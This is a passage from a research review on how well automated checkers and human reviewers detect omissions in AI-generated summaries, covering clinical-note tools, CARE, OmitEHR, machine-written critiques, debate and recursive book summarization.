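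The long prompt flagged 85.1% of the real notes with a verified omission and 44.2% of the cleared ones. After the researchers reset its threshold on these notes, it caught 32.2% of those with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best whole-summary judge caught 29.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. Listing therefore still has an advantage on real notes, but a much smaller one than on the planted errors. The researchers did not reset the pipeline's rule, so they have not shown that it can find omissions in real notes at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

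### Additions and facts that survive elsewhere

The pipelines are worse than whole-summary judges at catching additions and altered facts. Paired discrimination on these errors was 0.661 for the pipeline with graded facts and 0.79 to 0.94 for the eight whole-summary judges. A coverage score counts which source facts the note contains, so an invented statement doesn't lower it. The pump summary would get the same score with or without the coupling bolts. Fox and colleagues conclude that such a pipeline needs a separate check for additions.

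The long prompt scored 0.978 on additions and altered facts. It tells the judge to look for the transcript's facts in the note, then to check the transcript for support for the note's statements. Listing facts therefore doesn't have to weaken the check for additions if the method includes the second comparison.

Both methods fail when a note's main statement of a fact is gone but the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline's rule flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the long prompt flagged four, about as many as expected from its false-alarm rate. In 55 of the 61 such cases in the full collection, the surviving statement is under a different heading.

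Misplaced facts are not omissions under the definition of coverage used here, because the note still expresses them, so a checker that reports them as present is correct. Fox and colleagues argue that a clinician who reads only the section where such a fact belongs will miss it. If a longer pump summary had a section on operating restrictions, an operator might look there for the speed limit and never see it mentioned under spare parts. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section separately, which would treat the fault as misplaced information.

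### Learning salience from old summaries

The pipeline has a model judge importance afresh for each consultation. OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues' detector, instead learns what is important from clinicians' past summaries. To train it, they had GPT-5-mini compare each sentence in the records of 5,000 hospital admissions with the clinician's summary of the stay. GPT-5-mini marked 5.9% of the sentences as directly stated in the summary, 30.5% as indirectly reflected and 63.5% as absent. The detector learned to distinguish sentences that were stated or reflected from those that were absent.

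For a record with sentences *S* and a new summary *B*, its candidate omissions are

O(*B*) = TopK(*S*; *f*ₛₐₗ) ∩ { *s* in *S* : *f*꜀ₒᵥ(*s*, *B*) = 0 }.

Here *f*ₛₐₗ is the predicted salience of a sentence, TopK keeps the *K* sentences with the highest predictions, and *f*꜀ₒᵥ is 0 when the summary doesn't cover the sentence.

The trained model ranked salient sentences above others in the same record with an AUROC of 0.828 on 750 admissions that were not in its training data, compared with 0.806 for GPT-5-mini and 0.767 for a simple word-frequency model. On average, its top 100 sentences included 52% of those marked as salient, so a check limited to those 100 would miss many salient sentences.

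The detector's lead over GPT-5-mini is uncertain because the detector learned from labels that GPT-5-mini produced. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, the detector scored 0.820 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.857, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trained model also gained little from considering the other sentences in the record. A version that scored each sentence separately reached 0.825, though it had some information about the sentence's place in the record and how often it recurred. This suggests that a model can recognise much of what clinicians habitually include from the sentence itself. It doesn't show that the rest of the record rarely matters, because the few cases where one entry cancels another barely affect an average over hundreds of thousands of sentences.

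Two clinicians then reviewed the detector's ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries, along with ten from a pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to judge salience. They did not know which method had produced each candidate.

| Omissions confirmed per summary | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging salience |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

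The advantage is larger than the similar ranking scores would suggest. One possible reason is that the model that wrote the summaries (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and the model that judged salience prioritize similar content. The summaries would then already include most of what the second model rated as important, leaving only doubtful candidates. The study didn't test this explanation. It also didn't mix in sentences known to be unimportant or already covered, so we can't tell how often the clinicians would have confirmed a candidate that wasn't a real omission.

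Of the 179 OmitEHR candidates that at least one clinician rejected, clinicians called 146 unimportant and 66 already covered (they could give different reasons for the same candidate). Even a model trained on thousands of past choices made most of its mistakes about salience, which is the harder question according to the argument.

Screening a summary took under 20 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini checking coverage, or $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the same model judge salience as well cost about six times as much. Labelling the 5,000 admissions was a one-time cost of $678, after which scoring salience cost about $0.002 per record, compared with $0.134 for GPT-5-mini. The savings would cover the cost of labelling after about 5,100 summaries, excluding the cost of training the model.

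### Choosing how much a reviewer must read

OmitEHR checks a fixed number of sentences, but a hospital may want to limit the share of omissions that the reviewer never sees. Bedi and colleagues designed CARE to do this. A language model scores each source sentence several times for importance and for coverage. CARE shows a sentence to the reviewer if its importance is at least *τ* and its lack of coverage is at least *γ*. It sets both thresholds on a sample of labelled documents so that, with 95% confidence, the average share of a document's omissions not shown to the reviewer is at most 15%.

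The importance and coverage thresholds have to be chosen together. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and then added an untested coverage threshold, the share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%. Ignoring coverage is safe, but it means showing more of the source than necessary. On doctor-patient conversations, it meant showing 57% of the source, compared with 29% when using both scores.

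For three kinds of long document, CARE met its target only by showing 62–72% of the source sentences, so the reviewer still has to read most of the source. Scoring the longest records cost $0.87 per document, mostly for judging importance.

The labels explain much of this burden. The longest records average 359 sentences, and 61% of these, or about 219, are labeled as omissions. The summaries have only about 36 sentences. Some of the 219 repeat each other, and one summary sentence can cover several source sentences, but a summary of that length could hardly include them all. A checker that decides sentence by sentence what to include will select more than fits, like the checker who calls seven of the twelve pump facts important when there is room for four.

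In a preliminary study, three clinicians marked 50.4% of the labelled omissions without CARE and 60.3% with it, a difference that could be chance. The share with CARE rises to 79.0% if it also includes omissions that CARE highlighted, even when the clinician paid no attention to them. Reviews took about 11 minutes on average either way, and an automatic check found that the edited summaries improved by similar amounts with and without CARE.

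### When the fact is already named

If salience is the hard part, a checker that already knows which fact to look for should do well. The COVERAGE-TRACE method of Karkehabadi and colleagues tests this case. Let ℓ(*B* | *X*) be the average log-probability that a language model gives to the words of summary *B* after reading source *X*. The method changes the named fact to make a new source *X*′ and calculates

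Δ = ℓ(*B* | *X*) − ℓ(*B* | *X*′).

A large Δ suggests that the summary contains the fact. For example, one source reports that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. Changing this to two thirds should produce a larger Δ for a summary that gives the fraction than for one that mentions only "a large share". The full method averages Δ over up to three such changes.

The method's AUROC was 0.764–0.825, and the signal behind it depends on the named fact. Using changes that belonged to other examples reduced the single-change score from 0.713–0.779 to 0.533–0.553. But deleting the fact from the source worked about as well as replacing it. The signal also depends on wording, so the score dropped to 0.591–0.624 after adjustment for paraphrase. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed which of two summaries seemed to contain the fact.

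Naming the fact therefore doesn't make it trivial to check whether a summary covers it, at least for this method and these small models. Some of the test cases are also hard for a person to judge. One pair of summaries differs only in whether a period is described as "two years" or "several years", and some readers would accept the vaguer version as covering the fact. Twelve of the 80 pairs were constructed incorrectly, although leaving them out barely changed the results.

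Stronger models can do much better by reading the summary and answering directly whether it includes each fact. In FineSurE's tests, GPT-4 matched key facts to summaries about as consistently as people did. The weak results for COVERAGE-TRACE therefore reflect the limits of measuring coverage through word probabilities more than they show that coverage is as hard to judge as salience.

### Redoing the selection, or making it cheap?

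These methods may work because they repeat the writer's selection. The pipeline of Fox and colleagues spends about $0.41 of its $0.45 per note on listing and grading facts, before any model is given the note. Money is an imperfect measure of work here, because those steps use more expensive models and the grader produces long reasoning. Still, CARE also spends most of its budget on judging importance, and the clinicians' rejections of OmitEHR's candidates support the same explanation. A graded list of facts is close to a content plan, and Lin and colleagues suggest that their salience predictions could guide writing summaries as well as checking them.

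The other reading is that selection is needed but doesn't have to be expensive. Listing facts and grading them one at a time are simple tasks for a current model, and the long prompt does both in a single call for about five cents. The same list can also be used to check several notes about one consultation. With about four notes per consultation, the pipeline's cost falls from $0.45 to $0.14 per note. OmitEHR learns salience from one set of records and applies it to others for a fraction of a cent.

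Both readings are compatible with the argument that checking a summary is nearly as hard as writing it, which is about what a checker has to know. Making it easier to select the important facts makes checking easier, but it makes writing easier too. If the writer and the checker use the same list, the checker can still catch facts that the writer dropped, but not facts that are missing from the list or rated too low on it.

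Some of the savings also come from sparing the grader the hardest part of selection, deciding which critical facts to leave out. The pipeline requires every critical fact to be in the note, which is reasonable for a clinical note with room for all of them. But when a summary is a tenth as long as its source, grading facts separately leaves the reviewer with hundreds of candidates, as CARE's results show. Lin and colleagues shorten the list by ranking sentences and keeping only the top *K*, but a sentence's rank doesn't fall when a higher-ranked sentence already contains the same information.

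Learned salience avoids much of the work because clinicians already did it when they wrote thousands of summaries for other reasons. This helps a large hospital with years of similar records more than a factory with few old summaries. It works best for the kinds of facts that earlier writers had reason to include. Past pump summaries would mention many new seals and very few temporary speed limits, so a model trained on them might rank a new seal above a speed limit in the one week when the limit matters most.

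## How well do people find omissions, and do machine critiques help?

Language models caught additions more often than omissions in most of the tests so far, but the most direct comparison suggests that people do not. Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the objective errors.

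Omissions are therefore not especially hard for every checker to find. But the argument that they take more work to find applies to thorough checks, and physicians who missed at least two thirds of both kinds of error almost certainly didn't check thoroughly. A reviewer who skims a draft without opening the patient's record will overlook a wrong date as easily as a missing warning. Physicians also expect a reply to include certain things, so they may notice some gaps from the draft alone. Those expectations would help less with a summary of a 580-sentence hospital record. Fox and colleagues, who didn't test people themselves, treat the comparison as only indicative.

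People do better in some other settings. Without machine help, the three clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study marked 50.4% of the labelled omissions. Fox and colleagues consider this figure optimistic for ordinary practice, because the clinicians had the source beside the summary and were looking for missing content. Fox and colleagues also cite a study by Shen and colleagues (2026), in which twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. That task is easier than finding a missing fact, because a reader can notice a missing word by reading the report alone.

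### An experiment with machine-written critiques

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one topic from a text, such as the setting of a story. The researchers hired labelers to write summaries and criticise model-written ones, then trained a model on examples of both tasks.

The main experiment used passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens. Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one honest and one misleading, with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six other labelers, who hadn't seen the passage, each criticised one summary, so each summary had one critic with help from the model and one without. Those with help saw up to eight of the model's criticisms, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be, and could adopt any of them with a click.

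With help from machine critiques, labelers criticised 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The time they took barely changed. In an earlier trial, labelers wrote an average of 0.74 criticisms without help, 1.06 with four suggestions and 1.31 with eight, taking about six minutes in each case.

More criticisms don't necessarily mean better judgement, because labelers may have accepted bad suggestions. The misleading summaries allow a better test because their writers had described the planted flaws in advance. The writers later checked whether other labelers had found those flaws and whether the other criticisms were valid.

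| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and novel criticisms per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The two detection rates each have a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the difference of 18 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of valid criticisms hardly fell, which suggests that labelers weren't just accepting whatever the model generated. Even with the model's critiques, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

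These detection rates combine omissions with other flaws. The writers of the misleading summaries were told to vary the flaws, sometimes contradicting a part of the text that is hard to find and sometimes leaving out important details that are easy to overlook. Saunders and colleagues don't report a separate rate for each kind.

Most of the model's criticisms were about coverage, and its help increased the number of coverage criticisms more than any other kind. This may be partly because people overlook omissions more than other flaws, but the increase also reflects the mix of the model's suggestions, since labelers mostly adopted them and edited only 15.3% of those they used. Every summary also leaves something out, so a coverage criticism is always possible. Most of the additional criticisms were minor, and Saunders and colleagues describe some as nit-picky.

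The labelers' instructions may also have made omissions harder to find without help. The instructions told them to write as many different criticisms as they could, but to read only as much of the passage as they needed. The model received the whole passage, so it may have helped partly by covering parts that people had skipped. This benefit is real, since busy reviewers skip things too, but it may be smaller for people who read everything.

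Helping people compare summaries proved harder. In an early experiment, labelers chose the better of two summaries, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the judgement of five unassisted people. Criticisms written by people improved accuracy significantly, but the model's criticisms brought only small improvements that could have been due to chance.

### Clinicians with machine flags

In a more recent study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians marked 60.3% of the omissions themselves with CARE's flags and 50.4% without them, though the difference could be due to chance.

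CARE's flags alone covered 56.7% of the omissions, and clinicians marked another 22.3%. They therefore found about half of the 43.3% that the flags missed, nearly the same as their success rate without help. This is some evidence that the flags didn't make them stop looking, but it is weak because the omissions that CARE misses may be easier or harder for people to find than the others.

Clinicians didn't mark every omission that CARE had correctly flagged. If they marked 60.3% of all omissions, and 22.3% of all omissions were marked without a flag, then about 38% were marked with one, or two thirds of those CARE had correctly flagged. They may have disagreed that the rest were important, overlooked them, or seen no need to mark a sentence that CARE had already highlighted. The study didn't record whether they accepted or rejected each flag.

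### Recognising a poor summary and explaining what is wrong

If a model can criticise its own summaries, one might ask why it didn't write better ones. Saunders and colleagues compared its abilities as a writer, judge and critic by measuring the quality of the summaries that each ability produces:

- *Generator*: the model writes one summary.
- *Discriminator*: the model writes two summaries and keeps the one it rates as less likely to have a flaw.
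- *Critique*: the model writes two summaries and criticises each. People rate how valid and severe the criticisms are, and the summary with the less severe criticism is kept.

The *generator–discriminator gap* is how much better the discriminator's summaries are than the generator's. It was consistently positive for summarization, which seems to contradict the claim that judging a summary is nearly as hard as writing one.

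The test is easy to pass, however. Let *q* be the chance that the discriminator picks the better of two summaries, and compare its pick with one of the two chosen at random. Half the time they are the same summary, which counts as half a win. Otherwise, the pick wins with probability *q*. Its win rate is therefore

½ × ½ + ½ × *q* = ¼ + *q*/2.

A coin flip gives 0.5, the same as the generator, and a perfect judge gives 0.75. The gap is positive whenever *q* is above one half, so a positive gap shows only that the model can choose between two of its own summaries better than chance.

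Choosing the better of two summaries doesn't establish that it is complete. Suppose a model writes two summaries of the pump report and picks the one that includes the speed limit. If both leave out the delivery date and the lack of a spare, the model has chosen correctly, but the summary is still incomplete. The discriminator may also have chosen for reasons unrelated to omissions, such as an error or an awkward sentence in the other summary. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might even recognise a labeler's style and predict flaws because that person's summaries tend to have them.

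The measurement also relies on people to judge which summary is better, and the critique experiment showed that people miss many flaws. If labelers consistently overlook omissions, a discriminator can do well by predicting what labelers notice. So the positive gap suggests that models can judge summaries somewhat better than they write them, but it doesn't show that they can tell whether anything important is missing.

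For summarization, the model's unexplained ratings also led to better choices than its written criticisms did, even though people had checked the criticisms. Showing people eight criticisms per summary instead of one improved the choices, but the ratings still seemed to lead to better ones. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, but the advantage of ratings over criticisms stayed about the same across model sizes.

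This matters for omissions because a rating doesn't identify what is missing. If a model rates the pump summary as poor without mentioning the speed limit, the reviewer has to go back to all twelve lines of the report. Saunders and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they don't express in their critiques. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) studies a related gap, between a judge's scores and the information in its internal activations, using 1,600 news summaries and two judges with about 27 billion parameters each. The summaries are rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, so the ratings don't directly show whether a judge's activations contain information about a particular omission.

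The 2022 models were trained only to imitate people's examples. Current models that reason before answering may be better at describing the flaws they detect, but they also write better, so an improvement in criticism alone wouldn't show whether the gaps have grown or shrunk.

### Debating a summary

A critic can also be part of a *debate*, in which models argue for and against an answer and a judge decides. Ideally, an opponent points out what the judge would have missed. Saunders and colleagues tried a simple version in which a model criticizes a summary, and the summary passes only if the criticism isn't helpful. The same model estimated how helpful its criticisms were, in place of a human judge.

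Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model's criticisms help identify the honest summary when it is paired with a misleading summary of the same passage. Generating more criticisms and using the one with the highest helpfulness score made the honest summary easier to pick out, but the improvement levelled off below what the model achieved by rating each summary for flaws. They say that their helpfulness score may have favoured nit-picky criticisms over severe ones, and that debate might work better with larger models or harder tasks.

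More recent experiments have tested debate on other kinds of questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related subtopics, accuracy was 50.6% before debate and 58.4% after, but the difference was not significant. The weaker AI judges didn't benefit in the same way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for weak judges when the aim is to train a stronger model.

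Neither result applies directly to omissions. Debate over a summary could help if the opponent names the missing speed limit and the judge sees that it matters. But to win, an opponent can instead name any of the eight harmless omissions, and the judge then has to decide whether the summary should have included that fact.

### What a criticism proves, and what silence proves

A specific criticism spares the reader most of the search, because finding a named fact usually means looking at one passage of the source. Saunders and colleagues showed labelers quotations alongside the criticisms. This saved a little under a minute per summary but didn't change how many flaws they found. Highlighting the wording that the criticism shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

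Confirming that the summary lacks the fact and should have included it can be harder. *One note in three* (2026) surveyed commercial AI note-writing products and supplied the real notes used by Fox and colleagues. It used models to propose errors and a stricter panel of models to verify them. The panel confirmed 78 of 1,284 proposed omissions (6.1%) and 24.6% of proposed fabrications. At those rates, a reviewer would have to read about 16 proposed omissions to find a confirmed one, compared with about four proposed fabrications.

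The low rate depends partly on how strict the panel was. A physician on the team looked at ten of the rejected omissions and judged that eight weren't real omissions, but he couldn't decide on the other two. He had only part of the note for those two, and said of one that he would need to see more. One passage from the source is enough to show that a fact exists, but not that the note lacks it.

Pointing out a flaw reduces the search, but people may still disagree about how much it matters. In Lin and colleagues' review, two clinicians judged 250 omissions proposed by OmitEHR. Both confirmed 71 and only one confirmed another 70, so they agreed on 72% of the candidates. If each clinician confirmed about the same number, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.43. The clinicians had the full record, the summary and a short machine-written explanation of each candidate, so the disagreement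 didn't come from having to search for the fact. Saunders and colleagues' labelers likewise agreed about 75% of the time when comparing criticisms, no more often than when comparing summaries.

Silence is much weaker evidence than a criticism. Suppose 47% of a hospital's summaries contain an omission, the rate in the emergency department evaluation mentioned at the start. Suppose also that a critic flags 36.9% of the summaries with omissions and 6.2% of the sound ones, as Fox and colleagues' long prompt did on their planted errors. If the critic flags a summary, the chance that it contains an omission is

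(0.47 × 0.369) / (0.47 × 0.369 + 0.53 × 0.062) ≈ 84%.

If it doesn't, the chance is

(0.47 × 0.631) / (0.47 × 0.631 + 0.53 × 0.938) ≈ 37%.

If a critic flags an omission, the probability that there is one rises from 47% to 84%, but if it flags nothing, the probability falls only to 37%. This calculation is illustrative because its figures come from different settings, but the pattern holds for any critic that misses most omissions and rarely raises a false alarm.

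More critics can help if they miss different things. If two such critics make independent errors and neither flags a summary, the probability of an omission would fall to about 29%. If they always flag the same summaries, it would stay at 37%. Critics that learned from similar data, or from the same people, are likely to fall somewhere in between.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93, because their misses were only partly correlated. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He didn't measure false alarms, so the test doesn't show how many unnecessary criticisms an author would have to read to find those 93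 errors.

The problem is worst when the critic and the writer have the same idea of what matters. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote one of the three summaries and all of the suggested criticisms. It had also learned to criticise from the same pool of labelers it was now helping. If these labelers tended to ignore some kind of detail, the model would have learned to ignore it too, and the lack of criticism would have reassured them that nothing was missing.

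Bedi and colleagues tested CARE's check for additions by adding mistakes to the labels used to set its thresholds. When those mistakes matched the scoring model's own, the share of documents with an unflagged addition rose to 27% for the longest records, against a target of at most 15%. They didn't run this test for omissions, but the same risk applies because the models that labelled and looked for omissions came from the same family.

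CARE can meet its target for omissions and still miss some, because the target is an average. In 56–94% of the long documents, depending on the collection, it left at least one labelled omission unflagged. The share missed also depends on who labels the omissions. For doctor–patient conversations, CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions labelled by one clinician and 21.0% of those labelled by another, although only 15 such documents had clinicians' labels. A reviewer who sees no flag therefore can't assume that a colleague would find nothing missing.

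### Checking a book in pieces

Another way to make checking easier is to break the summary task into smaller ones. In *Recursively summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had a model summarize short sections of a book, then summarize groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary of the whole book remained. A person can judge each step by reading only the text that went into it, so they can supervise summaries of books they haven't read. Saunders and colleagues count this among the early experiments in using models to help people supervise other models.

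Each check is smaller, but checking the whole first round still means reading the entire book. Because the work is split into pieces, several people can share it, or one person can check a sample.

Summarizing in rounds also hides earlier omissions. A checker in the second round compares a summary with the first-round summaries it was made from, so a fact that the first round dropped is missing from both. If each of three rounds keeps 95% of the needed facts it receives, only about 86% reach the final summary, even though each checker sees only a 5% loss.

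An omission can go unnoticed even when no checker has made a mistake. Suppose the factory summarizes every maintenance report and then combines the summaries into a yearly account. In January, a technician notes that a coupling on pump 7 is slightly warm. The January summary reasonably leaves this out in favour of more urgent facts. In June the coupling fails, and the warm reading becomes the earliest sign of the fault. Someone who checks the yearly account against the monthly summaries can't discover that the reading is missing. They would have to read all the original reports to find it, unless someone told them which one to open.
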